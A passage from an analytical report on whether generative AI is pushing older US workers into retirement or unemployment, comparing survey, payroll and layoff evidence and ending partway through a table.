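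The figures on training are the hardest to reconcile with the retirement view. About half of older workers say they would like training, but only one in eight has had any. People who say they want training may not take it, but there is some evidence that many do. AARP (2025) and LinkedIn found that technology's share of the online learning sessions taken by workers aged 50 and over on LinkedIn rose from 19 percent in 2022 to 27 percent in 2025. People who take courses on LinkedIn are presumably keener to learn than most, so this is better evidence that many older workers are learning than that few are refusing to.

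Employers report a gap too. In AARP's survey, 38 percent said at least three-quarters of their staff used AI in their daily work, but only 22 percent said the same of their staff aged 40 and over. That age group is too broad to be good evidence about people near retirement, and it also includes many of the managers who decide how a company uses AI.

Among workers of all ages, a minority use AI frequently. Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees in February 2026 and found that 28 percent used AI at least a few times a week, including 13 percent who used it daily. Only 41 percent said their organization had integrated AI into its work. The view that older workers are retiring rather than learning AI depends on employers making them choose, but many had probably not faced that choice by early 2026, and some may retire before they do.

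Some of those who do face the choice keep working without trying to learn everything. Nayak, Gautam and Varanasi (2026), in *Concerns and Strategic Responses of Older Workers Navigating Generative AI*, interviewed 21 professionals in India between January and March 2025. Their average age was 57, and they were in, or moving into, "bridge" jobs, the paid work people do between their main career and full retirement. AI had made them unsure whether their skills would stay relevant, and those already in bridge jobs worried about competing with younger workers. They used AI for some tasks, deliberately kept others for themselves, and sold clients on the judgment that comes with seniority. A few took on work they would normally have thought too risky.

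Nayak and colleagues recruited through sites such as LinkedIn and Upwork and chose people partly for the range of AI tools they used, so their sample was unlikely to include anyone who had stopped working to escape AI. India also differs from the United States in how easily people can afford to retire. In a 2024 survey of older Indians that the researchers cite, only 29 percent had access to a pension or social security scheme. The interviews are more useful for showing that a worker who leaves her main career for an easier job, hoping to get away from AI, may encounter it again there.

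### What happened when computers reached the office

The closest precedent for AI is the office computer, which research has linked to both shorter and longer careers. Péter Hudomiet and Robert Willis examined the careers of older workers from 1984 to 2017 in *Computerization, Obsolescence and the Length of Working Life* (Labour Economics, 2022). According to AARP's summary, the wages of workers who adapted to computers more slowly than their younger colleagues began to fall, and these workers left their jobs at higher rates or retired earlier than planned.

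The fall in wages suggests how not learning a tool can lead to retirement even if the employer never insists on the tool. If the accountant keeps working by hand while her colleagues get faster, her raises may stop. Staying on is then worth less to her, so the same savings and the same tiredness are more likely to lead her to retire. She might tell a reporter that she chose to retire, and she would be right, but her options had become worse. The computer evidence therefore supports the idea that new technology can bring retirement forward, but it doesn't show that reluctance to learn does so alone.

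In *The Impact of Technological Change on Older Workers*, published in the ILR Review in 2003, Leora Friedberg found, by contrast, that people who used computers retired later than those who did not. Sanzenbacher concludes from her work that computers made it more attractive for frequent users to keep working. If computers were the reason these users stayed, that would be good news for older workers who take up AI.

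Learning to use computers may not be why some older workers retired later. Suppose two bookkeepers are both 60 when their firm buys computers, and one plans to retire at 62 and the other at 67. The second takes a course because she has seven years in which to use it, while the first doesn't bother. Both then retire when they planned. The computer user works five years longer, but the computer didn't affect when either of them retired. Economists call this a selection problem, and it is almost certain to arise here because people who expect to keep working have more reason to learn.

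The same problem affects the claim that people retire because they have not learned AI. If workers who ignore AI leave sooner, many of them may have ignored it because they already planned to leave. Researchers could get better evidence by asking workers about their retirement plans before their employer introduces a new tool, then following both those who learn it and those who do not. A firm could provide even better evidence by offering training to a random half of its older staff.

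Sanzenbacher avoids most of this problem by giving everyone in an occupation the same exposure score. An accountant's plan to retire next year doesn't change how much of accounting AI can do. Because the score is shared, he can test whether retirement rose in exposed jobs but not whether the people who retired had refused AI.

The effect of computers also faded. Hudomiet told AARP that the gap between older and younger workers eventually closed and that highly skilled people became more productive. Some did so without learning much about computers themselves. He remembers older professors who could not use computers but knew which research questions were important, so they worked with students who had the technical skills. Part of the gap would have closed anyway as workers aged, because someone who learned to use a spreadsheet at 35 in 1990 was 60 by 2015.

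It is hard to say whether AI will follow the same course. Computers may be a hopeful precedent, but *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy (2025)* cites several studies in which automation and digital technology harmed older workers more than others, and it describes older workers as less able to recover from setbacks. Weber, the Journal reporter, thinks AI is spreading much faster than the internet did and is changing more of what people do at work. If so, workers now in their late fifties could reach retirement before the gap closes.

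### Why retirement hardly rose

In Sanzenbacher's data, the share of people who left AI-exposed jobs and called themselves retired hardly changed after ChatGPT's launch. It should have risen if many older workers were retiring to avoid AI. People who still hold the retirement view have three possible responses, and each has some merit.

One possibility is that the effect is real but too small for the study to detect. Suppose that 80 out of every 1,000 older workers in exposed jobs retire in a normal year, spread evenly over the months, and that AI leads one in ten future retirees to leave six months early. Of the 40 people who would have retired in the first half of next year, four now retire this year, raising this year's total from 80 to 84. The retirement rate therefore rises by 0.4 percentage points, about the largest increase the study's margin of error allows.

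The increase would also be temporary. The next year's total would return to 80, because those four people would already have retired but four others would retire a year early. Sanzenbacher averages over 28 months of first interviews, which would shrink the increase further. Many people like Kerns could therefore exist without noticeably changing the estimate. One can fairly defend the view as a description of some workers, but only by giving up the claim that AI has caused a large wave of early retirement.

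Splitting the results by age would be a better test. The payback argument implies that a 64-year-old should respond to AI more strongly than a 56-year-old in the same occupation. Sanzenbacher reports one effect for everyone aged 55 and over, which could hide a rise in retirement limited to the oldest workers.

Another answer is that people leave without calling themselves retired. Robert Laura, cofounder of the Retirement Coaches Association, told Rogelberg that people often retire from their main career and then find lower-paid work they enjoy elsewhere. The survey would count them as employed. Others might say they are taking a break, which would put them outside the labor force but not among the retired. Sanzenbacher's estimate for everyone outside the labor force rose by more than his estimate for retirement, though not by enough to rule out chance. But the workers in the press stories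 think of themselves as retired, so if there were a great many of them, they should appear in the retirement figure.

That leaves people who quit to look for a job with less AI in it and have not found one. They count as unemployed, the group that clearly grew, so this version of the avoidance story fits the data best. But having too little time before retirement to benefit from learning AI does little to explain why they quit. Someone still applying for jobs expects to keep working, possibly for years, and so has more to gain from learning AI than a colleague about to retire. She might still quit out of weariness or principle.

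The strongest answer is that most of Sanzenbacher's "after" period dates from years when fewer employers expected their staff to use AI. Older workers' use of AI jumped from 16 to 23 percent in a single year, which suggests that the pressure has grown since. Kerns left in March 2026, and Sanzenbacher's last follow-up interviews took place in April 2026. A departure that late could appear in his data only if he had first observed the worker in March or April 2025. Those are two of the 28 monthly groups he could follow after the launch. Microsoft made its buyout offer in April 2026, almost certainly too late for anyone who accepted it to appear in the data.

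Retirements to avoid AI could therefore become common enough to measure in 2026 and 2027. AARP reports that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities expect a "significant" short-term increase in older workers leaving the labor force, even if AI eventually lengthens careers by making remote work easier. But if these retirements began only recently, they cannot explain the rise in exits that Sanzenbacher measured mostly before then. That rise was also clearest among people who were still looking for work.

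## The view that older workers are losing jobs and not finding new ones

People who leave work because they have had enough of it don't usually look for another job. The rise in unemployment among older workers in exposed occupations therefore suggests that many of the additional people out of work wanted to keep working. Employers may be cutting more older workers than before, or they may be cutting about as many while those workers take longer to find new jobs. News stories tend to conflate these two explanations.

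Sanzenbacher warns that older workers in jobs exposed to AI face shorter careers "if they cannot find new work", so the outcome depends on hiring as much as on layoffs. He cites Oracle, the database and cloud computing company, as an example of the layoffs.

### What happened at Oracle

Oracle shrank from about 162,000 employees to 141,000 in the year to May 31, 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs in fiscal 2026 amid AI-driven transition* (2026). The company spent $1.84 billion on severance and other exit costs, about five times as much as the year before.

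Oracle wrote in its annual report, quoted in Daily Sabah's *Oracle workforce down by 21,000 in year amid AI-led restructuring*, that AI technologies "have resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce." It also listed management changes, product transitions, performance issues, strategic shifts and acquisitions as reasons, so it is unknown how much of the 21,000 drop in its workforce was due to AI.

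Oracle also needed money to build AI data centers for customers such as OpenAI. Before the job cuts began, Ford (2026) described them in Bloomberg as a way to manage cash during the construction. Some of the cuts would fall on roles that Oracle expected to need less because of AI.

These two motives can be hard to tell apart in a study that relies on exposure scores. A technical writer's exposure score helps explain her layoff if software took over her work, but not if Oracle cut her job to help pay for a data center, since it might just as well have cut an electrician's. Layoffs made to fund data centers could still look like an effect of exposure in Sanzenbacher's data, because software companies employ so many people in exposed occupations.

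There is much less evidence about age. Michael Shepherd, a senior manager who kept his job, wrote on LinkedIn that the people leaving included senior engineers, architects and program managers, according to eWeek's *Oracle Axes Up to 12,000 Jobs in India, Its Biggest Hub*. Nina Lewis, who lost her job after 34 years, suspected that Oracle had used an "algorithm" to pick out high-level staff and middle managers, especially those with outstanding stock options. Oracle declined to comment when Moneywise asked about the reasons for the cuts.

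Senior people with a lot of stock tend to be older, so a company that wants to shed expensive staff will cut many people in their fifties even if it doesn't consider age. Former employees and a worker advocacy center, What We Will, surveyed 272 people who had lost their jobs at Oracle and found that 62 percent were over 40. The people who answered may not be typical, and the over-40 group includes people much younger than 55. Judging whether Oracle cut older workers at a higher rate would also require the ages of the people it kept.

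Even if Oracle did target older staff, its layoffs can't explain much of what Sanzenbacher measured. As many as 12,000 of the cuts were in India, and the Current Population Survey covers only the United States. The largest round came on March 31, 2026, so Americans who lost their jobs in it could appear only in the last of his 28 monthly groups, which had its follow-up interviews in April.

Oracle has kept cutting jobs since then. On September 14 it told some employees that it was their last day, two working days after disclosing that it had added $700 million to its restructuring reserve (Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle told staff on Monday that Monday was their last working day*). In October it expanded a program that gives eligible US workers six weeks' severance if they agree to leave (Chowdhury, 2026, *Oracle expands voluntary separation program for eligible US workers*). Suppose a 59-year-old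 would stay if she thought her job was safe, but takes the money because she expects to be laid off in the next round anyway. If she then looks for work, the survey might class her as someone who quit, along with people who resigned because they disliked the software.

### Accusations of age bias

Lawsuits against other employers are explicitly about age. *46-year employee says Unisys layoff targeted only older workers* (Romero, 2026) describes a complaint against the technology company Unisys. The former employee claims that all 13 people who lost their jobs in one layoff were 59 or older, though this is so far only one side's account. If half the staff had been that old and Unisys had chosen 13 people at random, all 13 would have been 59 or older about once in 8,000 tries. But companies don't choose at random, and one that closes a team whose members have all been there for decades can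 also end up laying off only older workers.

John Zeman, who worked in the communications department at X, formerly Twitter, alleges in a lawsuit that the company laid off 60 percent of employees aged 50 or older and nearly three-quarters of those over 60, compared with 54 percent of those under 50. *How AI Stands to Affect Gen X and Millennial Workers* (Spredemann, 2025) reports that in 2024 a California court allowed about 150 former employees over 50 to sue. The ruling did not establish that X had discriminated. The layoffs followed Elon Musk's purchase of the company in October 2022 and began before ChatGPT's launch. If Zeman is right, older technology workers were at greater risk in a layoff before AI could have had much to do with it.

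The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination complaints, received 12,965 age discrimination claims in fiscal 2021 and 16,223 in fiscal 2024. That 25 percent rise is measured from a pandemic year, and the claims come from every kind of job and are accusations rather than proven cases. In a December 2024 survey by the résumé site MyPerfectResume, 99 percent of respondents over 40 reported some degree of ageism at work. Because nearly everyone reported it, the result can't help distinguish one employer or year from another.

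The evidence of bias in training is slightly firmer. Michael Weiss, a lawyer whose firm has defended employers in recent discrimination cases, told Spredemann that some of these employers had assumed workers over 50 couldn't adapt to new systems, and that this assumption led to six-figure settlements. He has no obvious reason to exaggerate his clients' faults, but he is one lawyer describing his own cases.

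An employer can make the same payback calculation as the accountant who wondered whether to learn AI. Training a 62-year-old pays off only while she stays, and she may retire in two years. But a 30-year-old may leave for a competitor in two years, so an employer who trains only younger staff is guessing who will stay. US law forbids employers from basing that guess on age.

Bias in hiring is harder to catch than bias in layoffs, because applicants who never hear back don't know who got the job. Sanzenbacher mentions possible age bias only by referring readers to an Urban Institute paper, and his data don't measure it. They also don't show whether older workers lost jobs more often or took longer to find new ones.

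### Are people losing more jobs or finding fewer?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026), two Federal Reserve Board economists writing for themselves and not on the Board's behalf, looked at job loss and hiring separately. They used the same household survey as Sanzenbacher but compared people's employment status from one month to the next instead of a year apart. Their data cover workers of all ages from 2012 to May 2026.

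They divided occupations into four groups by the share of tasks that workers could do in half the time or less with a language model or software built on one. The job-loss rate is the share of employed people who become unemployed in a month, and the job-finding rate is the share of unemployed people who find work in a month. Both rates are averages for the whole period, while the last column gives the change since the end of 2022.

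| Share of tasks exposed | Typical jobs | Share of labor force | Job-loss rate | Job-finding rate | Rise in unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | Cashiers, cooks, janitors | 34% | 2.0% | 27.7% | 0.4 points |
| 25–50% | Nurses, teachers, truck drivers | 43% | 0.9% | 27.3% | 0.4 points |
| 50–75% | Accountants, secretaries | 19% | 0.8% | 24.0% | 0.6 points |
| 75% or more | Programmers, bookkeeping clerks, writers | 4% | 0.8% | 24.4% | 1.4 points |

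Carol, who kept the furniture wholesaler's accounts, would probably be in the bottom row. People in jobs like hers have always been less likely than cashiers to lose their work, but slower to find a new job when they do.

Unemployment rose by 1.4 percentage points in the most exposed group, compared with 0.4 in the two least exposed groups. Ahn and Carollo attribute the difference mainly to hiring. The most exposed workers' job-finding rate fell persistently after 2022, and it fell more than the other groups' rates. Their job-loss rate also edged up more than the others', but that difference was much less noticeable.

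Other measures of hiring show the same pattern. The share of the most exposed workers who moved straight from one employer to another fell, and it was still falling in the second half of 2025, after job switching had begun to recover overall. The number of vacancies per unemployed person has been below its pre-pandemic level since 2023 for highly exposed workers, but has roughly returned to that level for less exposed workers.

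The most exposed group is only 4 percent of the labor force, so its 1.4-point rise is weak evidence about most of the people in Sanzenbacher's sample. The gap between that rise and the least exposed group's also depends on how Ahn and Carollo treat unemployed people with no recorded occupation. When they assign exposure scores to all of these people, the least exposed group's rise is 0.9 points instead of 0.4, largely because of people entering the labor force for the first time. Few of those entrants can be over 55, so 0.4 points is probably the better comparison for older workers.

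Ahn and Carollo also measure AI adoption, which Sanzenbacher does not, using the share of an industry's job ads that ask for AI skills. About a quarter of the labor force works in exposed occupations in industries with high adoption, such as software developers at computer companies and financial managers at banks. Unemployment in this group rose by slightly less than 1 percentage point. It rose by about half a point among people in exposed occupations in low-adoption industries, such as construction managers. The difference between the two groups should have been smaller if exposure mattered only because exposed jobs happen to be office jobs.

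But unlike the exposure groups, the adoption groups may not contain the same kinds of workers throughout. An industry counts as a high adopter if its adoption rate exceeds the 2025 average. Adoption rose sharply in 2024 and 2025, so some industries and their workers have probably moved into the high-adoption group since 2022.

A good part of the gap in job-finding must also have existed before ChatGPT, perhaps because specialized jobs take longer to find. Since 2023, unemployed people from exposed jobs in high-adoption industries have been 7.7 percentage points less likely to find work in a given month than those from low-exposure jobs in low-adoption industries, after adjusting for age, sex, education and the supply of vacancies. Without those adjustments, the gap averaged 5.6 points over the whole period since 2012.

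The survey asks people who are still with the same employer whether their work activities have changed since the previous month. From around 2025, the share saying yes rose faster in the most exposed group than elsewhere. Ahn and Carollo also cite a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey in which firms were more likely to retrain workers in exposed occupations than to lay them off. These findings fit a labor market in which employers reorganize work around their existing staff and hire fewer new people. That would be reasonably good for a 58-year-old who still has her job, provided her employer includes her in the training, but bad for one who has just lost hers.

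An older professional who loses a senior job will probably apply for other senior jobs, and the mix of those that employers advertise has changed. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) sampled 9.4 million US job ads from January 2021 to June 2025 for *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*. They used a language model to identify the tasks in each ad and judge which ones AI could greatly speed up. By this measure, advertised jobs' average exposure to AI fell through 2023 and only partly recovered afterward.

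Employers can lower that average by advertising for fewer accountants and more site managers, or by taking tasks that AI can do out of the accountants' jobs. Wang and colleagues found that the changing mix of jobs accounted for 52 percent of the decline overall but 71 percent among senior jobs, where the adjustment also began earlier. A laid-off senior accountant could still apply for a rewritten accounting job, but an ad for a site manager would be of little use to her. However, "senior" refers to the level of the job, and many people in senior jobs are 40. A shift in the mix also doesn't prove that the number of senior accounting jobs fell, because employers may have added other jobs faster.

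By 2026, job-finding and job-switching rates had begun to recover among workers in exposed jobs and high-adoption industries, and vacancies per unemployed person had risen. Ahn and Carollo suggest that employers may have become less uncertain about the economy and about what AI can do. They still estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that AI has raised the natural rate of unemployment (the rate that remains once the economy's ups and downs even out) by about 0.2 percentage points.

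### Why a yearly comparison mixes the two

Sanzenbacher counts a person as unemployed only if she loses or leaves her job between the two interviews and is still looking for another at the second. His figure will therefore rise if people lose jobs at a higher rate or find new ones at a lower rate.

At the average rates, about 8 of every 1,000 people with jobs in the most exposed group lose them in the last month before the second interview. Of the 8 or so who lost their jobs a month earlier, about 6 are still looking for work, as are 4 or 5 of those who lost theirs the month before that. Over all twelve months, this adds up to 31 people who are unemployed at the second interview.

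If both rates stay the same for long enough, the share of the labor force that is unemployed settles at a level given by a simple formula:

unemployed share = job-loss rate ÷ (job-loss rate + job-finding rate)

With a job-loss rate of 0.8 percent and a job-finding rate of 24.4 percent, this comes to about 3.2 percent. The table shows what happens if the job-finding rate falls by 3 points, or if employers instead cut slightly more people. Both changes are illustrative assumptions, not estimates by Ahn and Carollo.

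| | Job-loss rate | Job-finding rate | Unemployed in the long run | Employed now, unemployed a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rates | 0.8% | 24.4% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Slower hiring | 0.8% | 21.4% | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| More job losses | 0.9% | 24.4% | 3.6% | 3.4% |

Slower hiring raises the yearly figure from 31 to 34 people per 1,000 with no extra layoffs. One more job loss a month per 1,000 workers has almost the same effect. Sanzenbacher estimates that unemployment rises by about as much, 0.28 percentage points, for a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure. His result could therefore come from slower hiring alone, more job losses alone, or both.

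The claim that slower hiring played a part is an inference, because Ahn and Carollo measured the slowdown among workers of all ages, and older workers may have fared differently. The calculation also leaves out people who stop looking for work, which older people are probably more likely to do.

The same arithmetic calls for caution about the finding that job loss changed little. Because so few people lose their jobs in any month, a change too small to notice on a chart can raise unemployment substantially. For long-run unemployment in the most exposed group to rise by 1.4 percentage points, the job-finding rate alone would have to fall from 24.4 to 16.7 percent, or the job-loss rate alone would have to rise from 0.8 to 1.2 percent. On Ahn and Carollo's job-loss chart, which has a scale from 0 to 4 percent, that rise in job loss would look like a slight upward drift.

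They also estimated the underlying trend in each rate, allowing for earlier trends and the business cycle, which is better evidence than the charts. For workers in exposed jobs and high-adoption industries, the trend in job-finding fell faster than in the other groups, and this was the main reason their estimated natural rate rose. It is fair to conclude that the fall in hiring was the larger part of the change, but the small rise in job loss may have contributed more than "little changed" suggests.

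### Workers over 55

Older workers lose their jobs less often than younger ones but seem to take longer to find new ones. Ahn and Carollo's regressions for the years since 2023 imply that a 60-year-old is about 0.2 percentage points less likely than a 40-year-old to become unemployed in a given month, and that an unemployed 60-year-old is about 3 percentage points less likely than an unemployed 40-year-old to find work in a given month.

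If the 40-year-old has a 24.4 percent chance of finding work each month and the 60-year-old has a 21.4 percent chance, and neither gives up, their searches will last an average of 4.1 and 4.7 months, respectively. After six months, 19 percent of job seekers like the 40-year-old and 24 percent of those like the 60-year-old will still be looking. The older worker is at a real disadvantage, but she will probably find work within six months.

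The estimate is also shaky. Another of their regressions, which adds remote work and compares people within the same industry, implies a gap of less than 1 point. Both regressions also treat people who stop looking the same as people who keep looking without success, so part of the gap may come from older people retiring during the search.

People whose old occupation has stopped hiring may be worse off than the averages suggest. *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy* describes older workers as less likely to move between occupations and sectors. A bookkeeper who can't find bookkeeping work at 35 can retrain as a nurse and have 30 years to use the qualification, but one who retrains at 58 would be close to 60 before she could start nursing.

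In AI-exposed jobs in high-adoption industries, older workers were overrepresented among the unemployed even before AI could have had much effect. From 2012 to 2026, people aged 55 and over made up 22 percent of those employed in such jobs but 26 percent of the unemployed people who had come from them. In less exposed jobs in low-adoption industries, they made up 21 percent of the employed but 15 percent of the unemployed. White-collar workers seem to face an age-related problem in the job market that cooks and construction laborers either don't face or avoid by leaving the labor force.

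Ahn and Carollo's most striking figures on older workers concern permanent job losers, unemployed people whose jobs ended for good. The table shows the percentage of this group that came from exposed jobs in high-adoption industries.

| Permanent job losers | 2022 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 25–54 | 23.5% | 31.1% |
| Aged 55–64 | 24.8% | 36.4% |
| Aged 55–64 with a college degree | 38.8% | 55.7% |

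Ahn and Carollo take this as a sign that AI has disproportionately raised job losses among people approaching retirement. That fits poorly with their main finding about hiring, and the figures don't quite establish it. The figures are shares of everyone in the category, not job-loss rates, so they could rise because fewer cooks and carpenters lost their jobs. They also count people who are still unemployed. If former bank managers take longer to find work, they stay in the count longer and their share grows, even if banks cut no more managers than before.

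However, hiring would have to slow severely to produce a shift this large on its own. For the share among 55- to 64-year-olds to rise from 24.8 to 36.4 percent, the number from exposed, high-adoption jobs has to grow by about 74 percent relative to everyone else. A fall in the job-finding rate from 24.4 to 21.4 percent would increase it by only about 14 percent. The rest would have to come from more job losses in these jobs, fewer elsewhere, or industries newly counted as high-adoption. It therefore seems likely that job loss among older white-collar workers has risen somewhat, although the figures come without margins of error.

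Another part of the same appendix seems to point the other way. Among unemployed people from the most exposed occupations, the share aged 55 and over was 3.1 points lower in 2023–2026 than in 2012–2019, while the share aged 25 to 54 was 5 points higher. In exposed jobs in high-adoption industries, the older group's share fell by 0.8 points. If employers had been singling out older workers in exposed jobs, you would expect the older group's share to have risen in both cases.

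Both sets of figures can be right. The rising shares among permanent job losers compare older people from exposed jobs with other older people, while the falling shares compare them with younger people from similar jobs. Older workers in exposed occupations may well be doing worse than older workers elsewhere but no worse than their younger colleagues. Sanzenbacher makes only the first comparison, since everyone in his sample is at least 55. A general slump in hiring for exposed jobs, affecting people of every age, could therefore explain his result without any age discrimination.

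### People who stop looking

In a slower job market, people also have more time to give up before they find work. Someone who would once have found a job in her fourth month of searching may now stop looking in her sixth, and she is then no longer counted as unemployed. This could help explain why Sanzenbacher's estimate for people out of the labor force rose by as much as his estimate for unemployment, if that rise was not due to chance.

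Ahn and Carollo provide little evidence on this. In their appendix, workers with higher exposure are generally less likely to leave the labor force, whether from a job or from unemployment. But that result covers the whole period since 2012, and they do not estimate how the pattern changed after ChatGPT's launch. Many people outside the labor force also have no recorded occupation, so the researchers had to fill in their exposure scores, in some cases with the average for people with similar education and demographics. For that reason, they left these movements out of their main analysis.

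They did find that in the quarter of the labor market with the highest AI adoption, movement from outside the labor force into work or job hunting declined over time, and participation dropped after the pandemic. This matters for older workers because some retirees would return for the right offer. But the figures cover all ages, and the drop in participation followed COVID-19, which itself affected who returned to work.

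Researchers could answer most of these questions about older workers directly with the Current Population Survey, which records whether unemployed people lost or left their last job and how long they have been looking for work. They could calculate monthly job-loss and job-finding rates for people aged 55 and over in exposed occupations, before and after November 2022, and pool several years of data to make up for the small number of older job seekers in any one month.

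## The view that experience protects older workers from AI

When employers hire less, job seekers suffer most, and many of them are just starting out. Research on AI and employment since 2025 has mostly found harm to these beginners and little to anyone else. Some economists go further and argue that AI makes experienced workers more valuable. If they are right, Sanzenbacher's finding that more people over 55 are leaving jobs exposed to AI is surprising.

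### Why AI might spare people who know the business

Suppose Carol joined a furniture wholesaler in her twenties and spent her days matching invoices to deliveries, following rules found in any bookkeeping manual. By 58 she knew things nobody had written down, such as which customers paid late but always paid, and which of the owner's plans would leave the firm short of cash in January.

Economists call the knowledge in the manual codified and the knowledge Carol picked up over the years tacit. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) suggest that AI may replace codified knowledge while making tacit knowledge more useful. An employer would then need fewer juniors to prepare the figures but would still need Carol to notice when the figures looked wrong.

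They tested the idea by having a language model score 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 on each kind of knowledge. The model's instructions gave programming and record-keeping as examples of codified knowledge, and negotiating and coaching as examples of tacit knowledge. Entry-level employment has grown more slowly in jobs that need more codified knowledge, and employment of mid-career and senior workers has grown faster in jobs that need more tacit knowledge. Only the result for mid-career and senior workers holds after adjusting for education. That is mildly encouraging for experienced workers, although the scores describe jobs, not how much any particular worker knows.

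Much of Carol's knowledge is also useful only to the wholesaler. Other firms have different customers, so if she loses her job, she loses a good part of what made her hard to replace. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, note that employers who restrict recruitment can protect their current workers at the expense of outsiders. Economists who write about outsiders usually have young people in mind, but an unemployed 58-year-old is also an outsider.

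Experience could therefore protect older workers as a group but do little for those who lose their jobs, especially since older people are less likely to change occupation. Workers in jobs that AI complements don't need to change occupation unless their employer closes or cuts their post.

### What payroll records show

The best-known evidence for this view comes from the payroll records of ADP, whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. Brynjolfsson's team first reported on these records in August 2025, and the August 2026 edition extends the data to June 2026. The main sample contains between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers under 70 each month, all at firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021. The team sorts occupations into fifths by AI exposure, using the GPT-4 ratings from the set of ratings that carries the most weight in Sanzenbacher's scores.

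They estimate that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs is 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers each group had at the start, the exposed jobs had 89 at the end and the others had 110, a difference of 19 percent. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025.

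Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two fifths most exposed to AI grew by about 10 percent. The table shows the difference in growth between the most and least exposed fifths, in percentage points. The second column uses a smaller set of firms that have been in the data since 2018. An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

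| Age | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | -17.9* | -19.3* |
| 26–30 | -4.8 | -7.4* |
| 31–34 | -1.4 | -3.0 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | -3.2 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | +1.7 |
| 50 and over | -0.9 | -1.7 |

The estimates peak among people in their forties and fall below zero for those aged 50 and over, whereas the oldest group should do best if each extra year of experience gave more protection. The negative estimate is too small to mean much, but it is also imprecise. Among firms observed since 2018, the margin of error for the oldest group runs from a relative loss of almost 7 percent to a gain of almost 5 percent. The payroll data therefore make a collapse in employment among older workers in exposed jobs very unlikely, but they are about as consistent with a modest loss as with no loss.

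The estimates for young workers are also less certain than the 19 percent figure suggests. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths falls from 18 to 9 points when the researchers account for the share of workers in each occupation with a college degree. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap is 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and 13 points in the payroll data, although the two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the differences they found.

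### Protected by 30?

Meng and Chen looked for the same pattern in the Current Population Survey, which Sanzenbacher also used. For each age group, they divided employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI by employment in all others, and measured how this ratio changed relative to the ratio for people aged 35 to 49. Between the first ten months of 2022 and the period from July 2025 to September 2026, the relative ratio fell by about 12 percent for people aged 22 to 25 and 8 percent for those aged 26 to 29, but hardly changed for those aged 30 to 34.

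So whatever protects people seems to be in place by their early thirties. That fits the theory that AI replaces beginners' tasks, but it doesn't show whether thirty years of experience protect workers better than ten. Meng and Chen can't answer that because their oldest comparison group stops at 49.

Their comparison also cannot show whether the older group itself did well. Four changes in employment go into their main estimate, which sets 22- to 25-year-olds against people aged 30 to 49:

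| Age | Most exposed jobs | Other jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | 0% | +8% |
| 30–49 | +9% | +4% |

Young people fell about 8 points behind in exposed jobs, while the older group pulled about 5 points ahead, for a combined gap of roughly 12 to 13 percent. The number of young people in exposed jobs did not fall. The estimate is also fragile, because the gap shrinks to 2 percent and could easily be due to chance when every combination of occupation and state counts equally, regardless of size.

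The Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which cover private employers by industry, show a different pattern. In the 21 states with the longest records, employment of 35- to 44-year-olds grew by about 2 percent in the most exposed industries and 7 percent elsewhere between the year ending in September 2022 and the end of 2025. Young workers did much worse, so the usual comparison between age groups gives a gap of 16 percent against them. Because that comparison measures only the difference between the groups, it makes 35- to 44-year-olds look protected even though their employment also grew more slowly in the most exposed industries than elsewhere.

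Meng and Chen found gaps of 15 to 18 percent in the same industries after the 2001 and 2008–2009 recessions, long before ChatGPT. Employers in this kind of office-based industry seem to cut back on young workers whenever business turns down. An age gap alone is weak evidence for the theory about tacit knowledge, because ordinary caution about hiring also produces one. However, 35- to 44-year-olds in exposed industries did not clearly fall behind those elsewhere in either earlier period, so that part of the recent pattern may be new.

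### A workforce can age without keeping its older workers

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) also used the Current Population Survey, and tried to account for how quickly AI has improved. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, they scored occupations at four stages of AI development: machine learning before ChatGPT, chatbots, reasoning models that work through a problem before answering, and agents that carry out longer tasks by themselves. They broke the work of nearly 900 occupations into 99,157 small pieces and had three language models judge how much of each piece AI could do at each stage. The average occupation's score rose from 12 to 45 out of 100.

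They then asked whether employment changed differently in occupations whose scores rose more. They report results for an increase one standard deviation larger, or about 12 points, which is roughly the difference between office support jobs and computer jobs. From the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2026, such an increase was associated with 8 percent fewer workers under 30. Most of the decline was among young people without a degree. Customer service representatives accounted for about a quarter of the decline, and computer and mathematical jobs accounted for 2 percent.

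The full-time workforce in these occupations became older and more educated. For the same increase in exposure, the share of full-time workers under 30 fell by 1.6 percentage points, and the share with a bachelor's degree rose by 1.8 points. A workforce can get older without anyone over 50 benefiting. If an office of ten has three people over 50 and does not replace two juniors who leave, the over-50s go from 30 percent of the staff to 37.5 percent, even though there are still three of them and their jobs may be no safer than before.

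The clear gains went to college graduates aged 30 to 49. Their numbers rose by about 4.5 percent in the more exposed occupations, and their hours and pay also rose. The estimate for everyone aged 50 to 64 was a fall of less than 1 percent, well within the margin of error.

Dominski and colleagues also ran an analysis using every quarter from early 2023 to mid-2026. In it, an occupation's exposure jumps when each new generation of AI comes into wide use at work, and the estimates show whether its workers fare differently afterward. The table gives both sets of results for a one-standard-deviation difference in exposure. Asterisks again mark results that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

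| | Under 30 | 30–49 | 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of workers, three-year change | -8.2%* | +0.7% | -0.8% |
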